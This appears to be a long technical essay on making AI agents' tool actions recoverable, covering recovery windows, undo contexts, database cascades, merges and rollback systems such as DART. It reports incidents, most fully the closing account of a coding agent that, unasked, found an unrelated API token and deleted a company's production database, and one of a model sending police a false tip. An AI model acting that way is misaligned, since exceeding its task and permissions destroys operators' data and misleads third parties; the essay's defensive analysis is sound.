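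Even a call that only reads can disclose information. To fetch a web page, an agent sends an address to the site's owner, and that address can contain a customer's name or a password. After an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats web requests as irreversible unless someone has approved the destination. They applied this rule to 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. It would have required approval before that action in all 29, whereas a rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have done so in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have produced nine more approval requests than the simpler rule's 1,895. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

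### Does a known cost make an action low-risk?

Waghmare and Sufi's compensable class requires a bounded, knowable cost. An action that costs at most $15 to put right can be low-risk. Suppose an agent reorders office supplies from a supplier that has agreed to take back unopened goods for a fee of $15 per order. If the agent can have only five orders open at a time, its mistakes can cost at most $75 before someone deals with them. Without the supplier's agreement, the possible loss is the full price of the goods.

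*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) formalizes such agreements. Before an agent acts, its operator sets money aside and specifies what the agent may touch, how recovery will work, which losses count and how to calculate the payout. If the action goes wrong, recovery runs first and the money covers the remaining losses. For a database deletion, the payout might depend on how many rows were not recovered and how long the service was down.

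In a simulated test, setting money aside to compensate for losses cut uncompensated harm by 49.8% compared with permission checks and local recovery alone. The system held the money on a blockchain, but an ordinary escrow account with the same payout rule covered losses equally well. The blockchain matters only if the parties don't trust anyone to hold the money. Either arrangement pays the customer but doesn't restore the missing rows.

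Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude data leaks, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation, regardless of the limit stated in the contract. Capping what the operator pays for a leak can't stop the leaked data from spreading.

An action can also harm someone else much more than it harms the company. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, a company sends a job offer before finishing its approval process, and then rejects the candidate. The company can withdraw the offer with one email, but the candidate may already have resigned from another job, and that loss won't appear in the company's accounts. The company's reputation can also suffer. A hotel might tolerate a few cancelled bookings and then stop accepting the company's reservations.

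Small losses also add up, especially because an agent can repeat one mistake quickly. If it misreads a date format and books the wrong night for 3,000 conference guests, a €20 cancellation fee for each guest adds up to €60,000. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the record that justified it, which would let the company find all the bookings that relied on the wrong date.

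Bindschaedler and colleagues' system would limit the damage sooner, because it checks the total before each new action:

E_open + P_max ≤ B

Here E_open is the most the operator might owe for actions still open, P_max is the largest payout for the new action, and B is the money set aside. With €1,000 set aside and a maximum payout of €20 per booking, the agent could make 50 bookings. It couldn't make the 51st until the operator added money or closed one of the first 50.

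## How long must the recovery window last?

Most of the remedies described so far expire, some after a few seconds and others after a month or more. The recovery window is the period after an action during which someone can still undo it. It protects only against mistakes that someone notices and reverses before it closes. If the trash folder keeps files for 30 days and the lawyer starts looking for the signed contract on day 31, the company has lost it.

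The window therefore has to cover the detection delay, which is the time it takes someone to notice a mistake, plus the time it takes to restore the data. Restoring one file takes seconds, but a whole archive can take days. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* gives a rate of about 10 million objects an hour, so restoring a billion objects would take around four days. Google Cloud's *Soft delete* lists a default window of seven days, which would leave a company that lost a billion objects less than three days to notice. Google Cloud recommends a longer window for very large buckets.

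Reaching the people who must approve a recovery also takes time. Fortanix, which sells software for managing encryption keys, lets customers reverse the destruction of a key for a set period. If changes to a group of keys need approval from several people, so does reversing the destruction of one. A window that closes on a Sunday is then useful only if those people respond at weekends.

### How mistakes come to light

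The table compares common recovery windows with the mistakes people are likely to notice in time.

| Recovery window | Probably noticed in time | Probably noticed too late |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 30 seconds (undo send) | A missing attachment, by someone who has just clicked "Send" | Anything an agent sends while nobody is watching |
| 48 hours (Railway) | The loss of a database behind a busy website | The loss of a database that only a monthly report uses |
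| 7 days (Google Cloud Storage, by default) | Missing product photos | A missing data export that nobody needs that week |
| 30 days (Gmail and Google Drive) | A missing document that a team uses every week | A missing contract that someone opens once a year |
| 93 days (SharePoint) | A missing file for a quarterly report | A missing tax record |

People usually notice that an item is missing when they next need it. If an employee opens a file once a quarter and an agent deletes it at a random moment, the employee will next try to open it within a 30-day window only about a third of the time. A short window can also close over a weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

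According to Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects stored data, people quickly notice when a database is suddenly emptied, but a slow loss may take days to attract the right person's attention. If an agent wrongly trashes ten files a day and someone notices after 45 days, a 30-day trash folder will still hold about 300 of the files, but the first 150 or so will be gone.

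In Google's experience, most hijacked accounts and data problems are reported or detected within 60 days, so it sees little reason to keep soft-deleted data longer than that. It lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common retention periods. But the 60-day figure doesn't show how many problems are found within 30 days. Among 19 data recoveries that Google studied, the hardest involved slow corruption or deletion discovered weeks to months after the faulty software went into use.

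People may take longer to notice an agent's mistakes than their own. In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) designed a command-line program that accepts requests in ordinary language. They point out that people who write a command themselves know roughly which files it will affect, but may not know this when they ask a model to do the job. If the model puts files in a distant folder, the user may not find them until much later.

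*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examined 22 failures in a personal assistant system that had been running since March 2026. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and finding them took roughly ten to a hundred times as long as fixing them. About 70% were found because a person read the assistant's output and thought something was wrong. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none. In one case, an error message ended up in the assistant's source material, and the assistant turned it into a confident, normal-looking analysis of an invented crisis at the AI company Hugging Face.

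Wu included only silent failures with a finished investigation, which leaves out failures that people noticed at once and those that nobody has found yet. Many of the 22 failures were faults in the surrounding software rather than mistaken tool calls. The study shows how long a failure in an agent system can stay hidden, but we can't use it to estimate a typical detection delay for deletions.

One external action by an agent went unnoticed even longer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among Claude's unintended actions. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, and that the company told them on October 7. Mitchell (2026)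 reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that the model sent the tip on July 18 and that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. If the website had let people withdraw a tip for 60 days, that window would have closed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

Frequent use doesn't always expose damage inside a document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. The three strongest had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. That figure is probably out of date because newer models have replaced them, but the errors matter here because they were few and severe, and nothing drew attention to them. A colleague could open such a document every morning and not read the damaged paragraph until the last good version had expired.

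### What a window is worth

A company can estimate how much a recovery window reduces its losses. The expected loss per call is

p × [q × r × C + (1 − q × r) × L]

Here p is the chance that the call is a mistake, q is the chance that someone notices in time, and r is the chance that restoration then works. C is the cost of a successful restoration, and L is the loss if the data is gone for good.

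Suppose an agent deletes customer projects, with these invented numbers: p is 0.002, or one mistake in 500 calls, L is $50,000, C is $500 and r is 0.95. Suppose also that the detection delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of five days. This means that a mistake nobody has found yet is equally likely to come to light on any given day. For a window of W days and a mean delay of m days,

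q = 1 − e^(−W/m)

A 48-hour window gives q = 1 − e^(−2/5), or about 0.33. Multiplying by r gives a 31.3% chance of recovery. The expected loss is 0.002 × (0.313 × $500 + 0.687 × $50,000), or about $69 per call. The table shows results for other windows.

| Recovery window | Chance of noticing in time | Expected loss per call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $100 |
| 30 seconds | Less than 0.01% | $100 |
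| 48 hours | 33% | $69 |
| 7 days | 75% | $29 |
| 14 days | 94% | $12 |
| 30 days | 99.8% | $6 |
| 60 days | More than 99.9% | $6 |

Now suppose the company keeps deletion permanent and has a person approve each call. An approver who catches 80% of the mistakes leaves an expected loss of $20 a call, plus the cost of the review. The expected loss is much higher with the 48-hour window and lower with the 30-day window. Approval and recovery break even at a window of about nine and a half days if reviews are free, and at a shorter one if they aren't. An approver who clicks through most requests and catches only 30% of the mistakes leaves an expected loss of $70 a call, about the same as the 48-hour window.

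Extending the window from 30 days to 60 saves only about 23 cents a call, because nearly all the remaining loss comes from failed restorations. Raising r from 0.95 to 0.99 would cut the loss with a 30-day window from $6 to about $2 a call. A company that already has a long window should therefore focus on making restoration more reliable.

A company with a short window can gain more by noticing mistakes sooner. In this model, q depends only on the ratio of the window to the mean delay in noticing a mistake, so cutting that delay from five days to one helps as much as making the window five times longer. With a 48-hour window, the shorter delay reduces the loss from $69 to $19, slightly less than the loss that remains with approval.

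Faster detection can take a lot of computing. Google uses a significant part of Gmail's computing power to check stored data for inconsistencies. Most of the checks run every day, and Gmail's developers expect to learn of such problems within 24 hours. The largest check is too big to finish in a day, so Google splits it into 10 to 14 parts and runs one part daily, which could leave some errors undetected for two weeks. Checks like these find only data that contradicts other data. If an agent deletes the wrong customer along with all that customer's orders, they would miss the mistake because the remaining data is consistent. Someone who knows the customers would be more likely to catch it from a daily list of deleted items.

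The $6 figure also depends heavily on the assumed delay. If the mean delay is 20 days instead of five, the loss with a 30-day window is $27, and approval is better unless a review costs more than about $7. The exponential curve may also be too optimistic, because it leaves almost no mistakes undiscovered after a month. If one mistake in ten surfaces only at an audit several months later, and the others follow the original curve, the loss with a 30-day window is about $16. A company should look at how long its own past mistakes took to surface, particularly the slowest ones, before relying on an average.

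The formula also leaves out harm that occurs while the data is missing. Adding that harm as H gives

p × [q × r × C + (1 − q × r) × L + H]

If the missing data costs the company $5,000 a day for five days, H is $25,000 and adds $50 to the expected loss of every call. The 30-day window now leaves an expected loss of $56. An approver who stops 80% of the mistakes also prevents 80% of this extra harm, which leaves $30 plus the cost of review, so approval may be the better choice again. A longer window doesn't reduce H, because the customer's project is missing from the moment the agent deletes it. But someone would probably notice losses of $5,000 a day in less than five days, which would reduce H.

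### Undo contexts

To use the formula, a company must know the window's length, which tools often don't specify. MCP's standard labels have no field for it. Waghmare and Sufi include an undo window in their tool records, but only as an optional field, and they didn't test what happens when a window expires.

The problem is worse when one call sets off others. Gyawali and colleagues propose that each service offer an undo routine for each of its calls and return an "undo context" with its response. The context would state any limits on undoing the call, such as a deadline, and contain the information needed to start the undo. A service that calls other services would combine their contexts with its own limits, for example by taking the earliest deadline, and return the combined context to its caller.

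Suppose an agent calls a tool named close_project at 14:00 on Monday, June 1. The tool makes three further calls.

| Call made by close_project | Undo window | Undo deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Move the project folder to the trash | 30 days | July 1, 14:00 |
| Delete the test server's disk | 48 hours | June 3, 14:00 |
| Queue an email telling the client | 30 minutes | June 1, 14:30 |

The tool returns a deadline of 14:30 that afternoon, the last moment when someone can undo all three effects. A developer who knew only about the trash folder might have given close_project a low risk tier because of the folder's 30-day window, which covers only one of those effects.

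The earliest deadline should determine the tier, but someone trying to repair the damage needs to know the others too. At 15:00 the client has the email, but the company still has almost two days to save the disk. Services should therefore return the separate deadlines along with the earliest one, and give each as a date and time rather than a number of hours, so that a slow chain of calls doesn't make the window look longer than it is.

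Gyawali and colleagues propose undo contexts for future services but have not built them. They expect some calls to allow undo only for a limited time and others not to allow it at all. A cloud service might undo an action but still charge for it. If a deadline depends on an event, such as a warehouse shipping an order, it is safest to assume the window closes at the earliest time the event could happen. Likewise, a harness should assume there is no window if a service returns no undo context.

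An undo context also arrives only after the call has run, which is too late to decide whether the call needed approval, so the tool's developer has to declare in advance the shortest window the tool might give. The returned deadline is still useful afterwards. In the example, the harness could alert a project manager at 14:05 and hold the email if nobody replies.

### Why windows can't simply be longer

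Longer windows take up more storage. If an agent deletes 50 GB a day, a 30-day window holds 1.5 TB of deleted data and a one-year window holds about 18 TB. Google Cloud says the effect on a customer's bill depends mostly on how much they delete. A long window is especially wasteful when agents create and discard many temporary files, so a company might keep those files for a day and customer records for two months. It can also vary the window by type of copy. Google describes keeping frequent snapshots for a few days and cheaper full copies for longer, which lets a company recover older data but with fewer points in time to choose from.

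A window can also shrink when space runs out. NaSh's design saves the old version of every file a command changes, so the user can undo the command later. Gyawali and colleagues suggest automatically discarding the oldest saved versions when the disk gets too full. If the saved versions have 200 GB of space and the agent replaces 5 GB of files a day, the window is 40 days. If the agent then starts converting a video archive and replaces 100 GB a day, the window falls to two days without anyone changing a setting. Accidentally overwriting thousands of files can also shorten the window, because the old version of each file has to be saved. The harness should check how far back the saved versions go and require approval again when the window becomes too short.

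The law can also limit how long a company keeps deleted data. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when a company no longer needs it. The company must then erase the data "without undue delay" unless an exception applies, for example a legal duty to keep it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

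How this duty applies to backups is unsettled. In 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, coordinated a review in which 764 organizations answered questions from 32 authorities. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), half of the authorities that responded were concerned about personal data in backups. Many organizations had no specific procedure for erasing it. Some waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one, for example after a month. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup isn't always advisable and suggests further guidance on what "undue delay" means for backups.

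Restoring a backup can also undo an erasure. Suppose a customer asks a company to erase their data on Wednesday, and on Friday an agent drops the customer table. If an administrator restores Tuesday's snapshot, the customer's data is back in the database. The EDPB says organizations that leave their backups unchanged should track erasure requests and apply them to restored systems as far as possible. The company has to store its list of requests outside the database, or restoring the snapshot will remove Wednesday's request too.

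One organization in the review has a partial way to keep a recovery window. When its retention period for a person's data ends, a tool moves the data to where employees can't access it, then permanently erases it a month later. The EDPB calls this an interesting solution, but that doesn't establish whether a company could wait a month after someone asks for erasure.

### Deletions that are meant to be final

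Sometimes people delete data so that no one can recover it. Suppose an employee accidentally saves a password in a shared Google Drive document and asks an agent to delete the document. Moving the document to the trash isn't enough, because colleagues can still open it there. But the agent may report that it has deleted the document, and the employee may believe the password is safe.

The same problem is harder to avoid in Google Cloud Storage, where nobody can permanently delete a soft-deleted object until its window ends. People can't read the object while it is soft-deleted, but someone with the right permission could restore it and then read it. If the object contains a password, changing the password makes every remaining copy useless, but a company can't change a patient's medical history.

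A final deletion takes time to reach every copy. Google Cloud typically finishes removing a customer's data from its active systems about two months after the request, and its backups can hold the data for up to 180 days. Google keeps those backups for disasters, so a customer shouldn't count on them to reverse an agent's mistake. The customer may be unable to recover data that Google still holds.

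The capture rule described earlier can also conflict with permanent erasure. A harness that saves a copy before every deletion will do so even when a customer has asked for erasure, and may put the copy somewhere the company's erasure procedure doesn't cover. Developers should give agents one tool that moves items to the trash and a separate tool that requests permanent erasure. The erasure tool needs a person's approval for each call and should also find the copies the harness made.

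## What happens to effects that spread and to work done afterwards?

A restoration can go wrong even with a complete copy and plenty of time left to use it. The agent's action may have changed things the copy doesn't cover, or people may have kept working since the mistake, in which case putting the old state back destroys their later work.

### Deleting one customer from three tables

Suppose a company keeps its customers, orders and support tickets in a PostgreSQL database:

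```sql
CREATE TABLE customers (
  id          INT PRIMARY KEY,
  name        TEXT NOT NULL
);

CREATE TABLE orders (
  id          INT PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id INT REFERENCES customers ON DELETE CASCADE,
  total       NUMERIC
);

CREATE TABLE tickets (
  id          INT PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id INT REFERENCES customers ON DELETE SET NULL,
  subject     TEXT
);
```

An agent mistakenly deletes customer 42, who has three orders and two tickets. The CASCADE rule makes PostgreSQL delete the three orders as well. The SET NULL rule keeps the tickets but clears their customer number. PostgreSQL returns "DELETE 1", which counts only the row in the customers table, so the agent may tell its user that it removed a single record.

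The harness saved that row before the call, and an administrator puts it back.

| Table | Before the deletion | After the deletion | After restoring the customer's row |
|---|---|---|---|
| customers | Customer 42 | No customer 42 | Customer 42 |
| orders | Three orders | None | None |
| tickets | Two tickets for customer 42 | Two tickets with no customer | Two tickets with no customer |

Anyone who only checks whether customer 42 exists again will conclude that the recovery worked, even though the customer's two tickets still have an empty customer number. The tickets may be harder to repair than they look, because if tickets from other deleted customers also have an empty customer number, nothing in the table shows which two belonged to customer 42.

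To make this deletion recoverable, the harness has to copy the linked rows from all three tables. It should lock the customer's row first, so that nobody can add a fourth order between the copy and the deletion. To undo the deletion, the administrator has to restore the customer before the orders, because PostgreSQL rejects an order that points to a missing customer.

Developers can also stop the deletion from spreading. According to PostgreSQL's manual, CASCADE is appropriate when the linked row is a component that can't exist by itself, such as one line of an order. For independent things, a rule such as RESTRICT, which blocks the deletion while linked rows exist, is more appropriate. A program must then run two commands to delete both. This suits agents well, because the harness can treat the deletion of the orders as a separate call with its own copy and risk tier.

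### Cascades that leave no record

In PostgreSQL, the archive trigger described earlier also copies rows that a cascade deletes. In MySQL, another widely used database program, it normally doesn't.

In an example from Oracle, which develops MySQL, a trigger is meant to write to an audit log whenever a child row is deleted. When someone deletes the parent row, the cascade deletes the child row without running the trigger, so the audit log stays empty. This problem had been on MySQL's bug list for nearly 20 years. Version 9.7 can run triggers during cascades but leaves the feature off by default because some applications may depend on the old behavior. A company that relies on a trigger to archive deleted orders and never changes this setting could restore a customer and find none of their orders in the archive.

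With the setting on, a failure in any of these triggers cancels the whole deletion. A recovery mechanism should work this way, because otherwise a broken archive would let the deletion go ahead without a copy.

MySQL's change log had a similar gap. Oracle explains that before version 9.6 (InfoQ, 2026), a log that recorded changes row by row included the deletion of the parent row but not the deletions that followed from it. According to MySQL's manual, a replica (a second MySQL server that follows the log) runs the cascade itself. But an analytics program that only reads the log could keep counting the three orders. Someone who tried to rebuild the lost rows from the log would find the customer but not the orders.

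### Effects that restoring the item doesn't reverse

Recovering a deleted cloud resource doesn't always restore everything linked to it. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys, keeps a deleted vault for 90 days by default. Deleting the vault also deletes the role assignments that give people and programs access to it, along with its Event Grid subscriptions, which notify other programs of events. Microsoft warns that recovering the vault restores neither, so someone has to create them again. Until the role assignments are back, a company's website could be unable to read the recovered passwords.

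Other effects depend on what a company has connected to its database. When customer 42's row disappears, a mailing service might drop the address, a search index might remove the account, and a scheduler might cancel the next delivery. Restoring the row may not reverse these changes, and it can cause new ones. If the company's software sends a welcome email whenever someone adds a customer, customer 42 will get one, and nobody can recall it.

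A developer can find many of these effects by deleting a test customer, restoring it, and comparing everything connected to the database before and after. The comparison should cover scheduled jobs, permissions and copies in other systems.

### Restoring a file over a colleague's edits

A restoration can also reverse too much. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. In each trial, an agent edited a file, and sometimes a second person edited it afterwards. The harness then tried to undo the agent's edit by restoring the whole saved file, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, or using a three-way merge.

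A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file. Suppose the agent changes the price in a contract's second paragraph from $400 to $500, and a colleague then changes the delivery date in the fifth. The merge finds the agent's change by comparing the original with the agent's version, and the colleague's change by comparing the agent's version with the current file. Because the changes are in different paragraphs, the merge can restore the $400 price and keep the new date.

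| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Undid the agent's edit | Undid the agent's edit | Undid the agent's edit |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erased that person's work | Stopped and left the file alone | Undid the agent's edit and kept the later one |
| Someone edited the same line | Erased that person's work | Stopped and left the file alone | Stopped and left the file alone |

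Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the decision to a person, which is reasonable. If the colleague had changed the agent's $500 to $450, the right price could be $400 or $450, and the files don't show which.

Each result was the same in four trials, but the trials differed only in the file's characters and line endings, so they amount to one test repeated. The edits also came one after another, so Waghmare and Sufi didn't test what happens if someone saves the file while the harness is restoring it.

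A merge can also succeed but leave the document wrong. Suppose the colleague, seeing a price of $500, had added a deposit of "10%, or $50" in the seventh paragraph. The merge would restore the $400 price and keep the $50 deposit, because the edits don't overlap.

### The same mistake in a database and in Git

In another trial, an agent created a table in SQLite and someone else added a row to it. Dropping the table undid the agent's action and restored the database exactly to its original state, but it also destroyed the new row. A test that only compared the database with its original state would have reported a perfect recovery. Waghmare and Sufi therefore argue that a restoration needs to be checked both to confirm that the mistake is gone and to confirm that later legitimate work is still there. When they added a guard that checked for later changes, it blocked the drop and the row survived.

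For an update to an existing row, the check and the restoration can be a single command. Suppose an agent changed customer 42's address from 5 Mill Lane to 9 Hill Road:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET address = '5 Mill Lane'
WHERE id = 42 AND address = '9 Hill Road';
```

The command restores the old address only if the agent's value is still there. In the trials, commands of this kind also worked when someone had since changed a different row. When someone had changed the same row, the command matched no rows and the later value stayed. Nobody can change the address between the check and the update, as with the relay's claim on a held email.

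This behavior fits a definition of selective undo in *Baseline* (2025), which describes a data versioning system. Under that definition, undoing an old operation should produce the state that would exist if the operation had never happened but all the later ones had. If somebody has since overwritten the value, undoing the earlier write should change nothing.

In the Git trial, the undo removed the wrong commit. Git stores work as a chain of commits, and one common way to undo the latest commit is to move the branch back to HEAD~1, the commit before it. In the trial, an agent made a commit and a contributor then added another. Moving the branch back one place removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's. The contributor's file was still on the disk, so the work wasn't lost.

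The instruction referred to a position in the chain instead of a particular commit, and that position had moved. A guard that checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest stopped the operation. Git's revert command avoids the problem by taking a commit's ID and adding a new commit that reverses it, though overlapping edits can cause conflicts, as they can in a merge.

Moving a Git branch back also caused a problem that didn't involve a second person. When the agent's commit had completed a merge of two branches, the move restored the files but not the markers Git uses to record that a merge is in progress. If the user then commits the files again, Git records an ordinary commit with no link to the second branch.

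Agents usually avoid overwriting other people's edits, but their tools often don't prevent it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three programming agents that run in a terminal. Only Claude Code's own writing tool rejected a write based on an outdated reading of the file, and in all three agents a shell command could overwrite the other person's edit. The edit still survived in all 99 valid runs with real models, because the model reread the file or only added to it. This is reassuring about ordinary editing, but a restore script that copies a saved file back doesn't reread the current one, so it needs an explicit check for later edits.

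### When a possible rollback is still wrong

The $50 deposit was a problem because it depended on the price. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system built around this kind of dependence. In its example, an agent has to arrange a meeting. One step reads three people's calendars and proposes times, and the next picks a time and sends the invitations. Then it turns out that the first step used an outdated copy of the calendars.

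The software can easily go back to the start of the calendar step and run it again. But the invitations have already gone out. If they were for Tuesday at 3 p.m., the new list may not include that time. The agent's records would then contain invitations with no step in its history that produced them, while the guests plan to attend.

DART, published in May 2026, saves a checkpoint when a step begins. It saves later ones only at points that pass four tests:

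Recoverable(b, I) ⟺ Decidable(b, I) ∧ Closed(b, I) ∧ Separable(b, I) ∧ Controllable(b, I)

Here b is a possible restore point and I is one run of a step. The point is decidable if the software can identify which run it belongs to, which matters when an agent has done the same step twice. It is closed if the step has finished a complete piece of work for the next step to use. It is separable if going back to it repeats only that step's work, and controllable if the rules on side effects allow going back past it.

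A point that passed these tests can become unusable later, so DART checks again when a step fails. It allows a rollback only if it has identified the failed step, has a checkpoint for that step and can keep the rollback within that step. It refuses if the rollback would cross an effect that the rules protect, or if a later completed step has used the failed step's output. DART restores the most recent checkpoint that meets all these conditions. If there isn't one, it reruns the whole task.

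To find later steps that used the output, DART compares what each step wrote with what the others read:

Iₚ ⇝ I_q ⟺ W(Iₚ) ∩ R(I_q) ≠ ∅

Step I_q depends on step I_p if I_q read something that I_p wrote. The calendar step wrote a list of times and the invitation step read it, so DART blocks the rollback. Developers list the reads and writes conservatively, so DART may also block some harmless rollbacks. For example, if the invitation step had read the list but ignored it, DART would still treat it as dependent.

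Yang and colleagues prove that some blocking of this kind is necessary. Suppose a system rolls back the earlier step but keeps the later one and does nothing to cancel or correct it. The later step's result then depends on an output that no longer exists, so the system can't guarantee that the final state matches any correct run of the task. A system that allows every rollback it can mechanically perform will allow this one too, and will produce invalid results in such cases unless the new output happens to match the old one, as it would if the second calendar search offered Tuesday at 3 p.m. again.

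Rerunning the whole task isn't always safe either, although Yang and colleagues describe it as safe but wasteful. Rerunning this one would send a second set of invitations, and someone would still have to cancel the first.

### How well DART worked

The main tests used agents for navigation, filling in schedules and diagnosing faults. In the hardest cases, a step failed after the agent had completed work that the recovery had to preserve. The table shows the median number of actions each method repeated in these cases.

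| Task | Restart the failed step from its beginning | DART | Rerun the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Failed | 1 | 18 |
| Schedules | Failed | 1 | 29 |
| Diagnosis | Failed | 2 | 16.5 |

In one scheduling case, the agent submitted its form and then failed while displaying the result. Restarting the step would have returned the agent to a point before the submission. DART resumed from a checkpoint after the submission, so it only had to repeat the display. On easier cases, where a restart would not have lost such work, DART did about as well as simpler methods.

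The researchers also built a comparison system on the checkpoints in LangGraph, a popular library for building agents. It handled the navigation cases well, and faster than DART, but failed the hard scheduling cases. In a separate check, they tried to roll back a scheduling step whose output two later steps had already used. DART blocked the rollback, but with its dependency check off, it allowed the rollback and lost both later steps. A LangGraph-style restore also lost them.

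Across five kinds of task, DART considered 47 rollbacks. It allowed 35, none of which did harm. It refused the other 12, seven because of a protected effect and five because a later step had used the output. Forcing any of those 12 would have been unsafe. The researchers inserted the failures and wrote the rules that defined a safe result, so these figures are less independent than they look.

DART also responds only to failures that produce a signal, such as a timeout or missing input. An agent that deletes the wrong customer gets a normal reply, so a person has to notice the mistake first. Someone also has to describe each step's reads, writes and effects in advance, which took 27 minutes for the scheduling agent in the one session the researchers timed.

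### Restoring only what the mistake affected

DART determines whether one failed step can be undone on its own. When later steps used its output, the next best option is to redo those steps and keep the rest. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for users who change their instructions halfway through a task. The system records which data each step read and which earlier steps it built on. If the user changes the budget for a trip, the system stops or repeats the steps that read the budget and any steps that used their results. It keeps a step that only looked up visa rules.

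This is more selective than the method Zhai and colleagues tested, which undid everything back to the first conflict. With two existing agent programs, Qi and colleagues' system made 31% to 44% fewer calls to the model than a method of that kind, and 41% to 56% fewer than starting again. The savings may be smaller in practice. Of the 20 real changes of instruction the researchers examined from programming sessions, only six seemed to leave an independent branch of work after the first conflict. In replays of real code reviews, the system repeated 13% less work but didn't finish measurably sooner.

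Selective recovery depends on how good the records are. In 48 cases without detailed records, Qi and colleagues' system redid everything because it couldn't identify what to keep. This is slower but safe, whereas assuming that an unrecorded dependency doesn't exist could leave wrong results in place. The system also rechecks every reused result just before it takes effect, in case the user has changed something else in the meantime.

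A wrong fact in an agent's memory can spread in the same way. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a repair method that traces which conclusions and actions came from the faulty memory, then keeps those with independent support. Suppose an agent wrongly remembers that a client is in Germany, so it writes in German and charges German sales tax. If the client's own emails are in German, the agent can keep writing in German and needs to redo only the tax. The method can't undo outside effects, such as an invoice the client has already paid.

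Nobody can reconstruct all these links after the fact. *Always-On Agents* points out that a system has to record an action's dependencies at the time the agent acts, because a later rollback has only that record to work from. The same need arises in ordinary software, such as Oracle's main database. According to Oracle, its Flashback Transaction feature can reverse a transaction and those that depend on it while everyone else keeps using the database. But Oracle's *OCI-55511*, a page about one of the feature's errors, explains that the undo can fail if the administrator never turned on the extra logging it needs, because dependencies then go undetected.

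Reversing an action along with everything that depends on it can remove work people want to keep. If an agent creates a customer account by mistake and a colleague enters a real order under it, reversing the account and its dependents deletes the order too. Reversing only the account would leave the order without a customer, which the database may not allow. Someone has to move the order to the right account first.

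Selective restoration can also take far longer than restoring everything. In April 2022, the software company Atlassian accidentally deleted customers' sites by running a script with the wrong settings and the wrong list of IDs. Atlassian says 775 customers lost access, some for up to 14 days, although none lost more than five minutes of data. The backups were fine. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* reports that the company could restore all its customers into a new environment, but hadn't automated restoring a large group into one that other customers were still using. A company that plans to rely on selective restoration has to build and practice it before a mistake happens.

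### Recoverability decays as people use the result

Restoring the old value completely undoes a mistake only if no one has relied on the new one yet, as with the delivery address discussed earlier. If an agent sets the wrong price for a product in an online shop and a customer orders it, the company will have to correct the price and also refund the customer or accept a loss.

The recovery window therefore closes, for exact restoration, when someone first relies on the change or when the copy expires, whichever comes first. A simple model shows how much this matters. If the time until first use and the detection delay are independent and both follow the exponential distribution used earlier, and the copy lasts long enough, the chance of finding the mistake before anyone relies on it is

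u / (u + m)

where u is the mean time until first use and m is the mean detection delay. The table uses invented values of u.

| What the agent changed | Mean time until first use | Chance if detection takes 5 days on average | Chance if detection takes 1 hour on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price of a popular product | 15 minutes | 0.2% | 20% |
| A shared draft | 7 days | 58% | 99% |
| An archived report | 1 year | 99% | More than 99.9% |

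A 30-day version history protects the archived report well but does almost nothing to make the price change exactly restorable. The model overestimates how recoverable the effects are when people discover the mistake by using the result, because by then the first use has already happened. For example, a customer who has already ordered a laptop might ask why it cost only $9.

Even quick detection isn't enough for the popular product, so the company has to delay the first use of a new price. It could have the agent write new prices to a draft list that the shop loads an hour later, after a program has flagged any price that changed by more than 20%. For the shared draft, the harness can record the file's version number after the agent's edit. If the number is the same when someone asks to undo the edit, the harness can restore the saved file at once. If it has changed, the harness should try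 a merge and show the result to the people who edited the file since.

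## Who or what can destroy the means of recovery?

Restoring data requires a surviving copy, so anyone who can delete the copy, including the agent that made the mistake, can make the mistake permanent. In April 2026, a programming agent deleted a company's live database with one API call, and the company's recent backups disappeared from its dashboard at the same time.

### The PocketOS deletion

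PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* dates the deletion to Friday, April 24.

The company was using Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for Railway's volumeDelete call.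 The volume the agent chose held the production database.

The call took nine seconds and needed no confirmation. It also skipped Railway's 48-hour wait, which then covered only deletions made in the dashboard.

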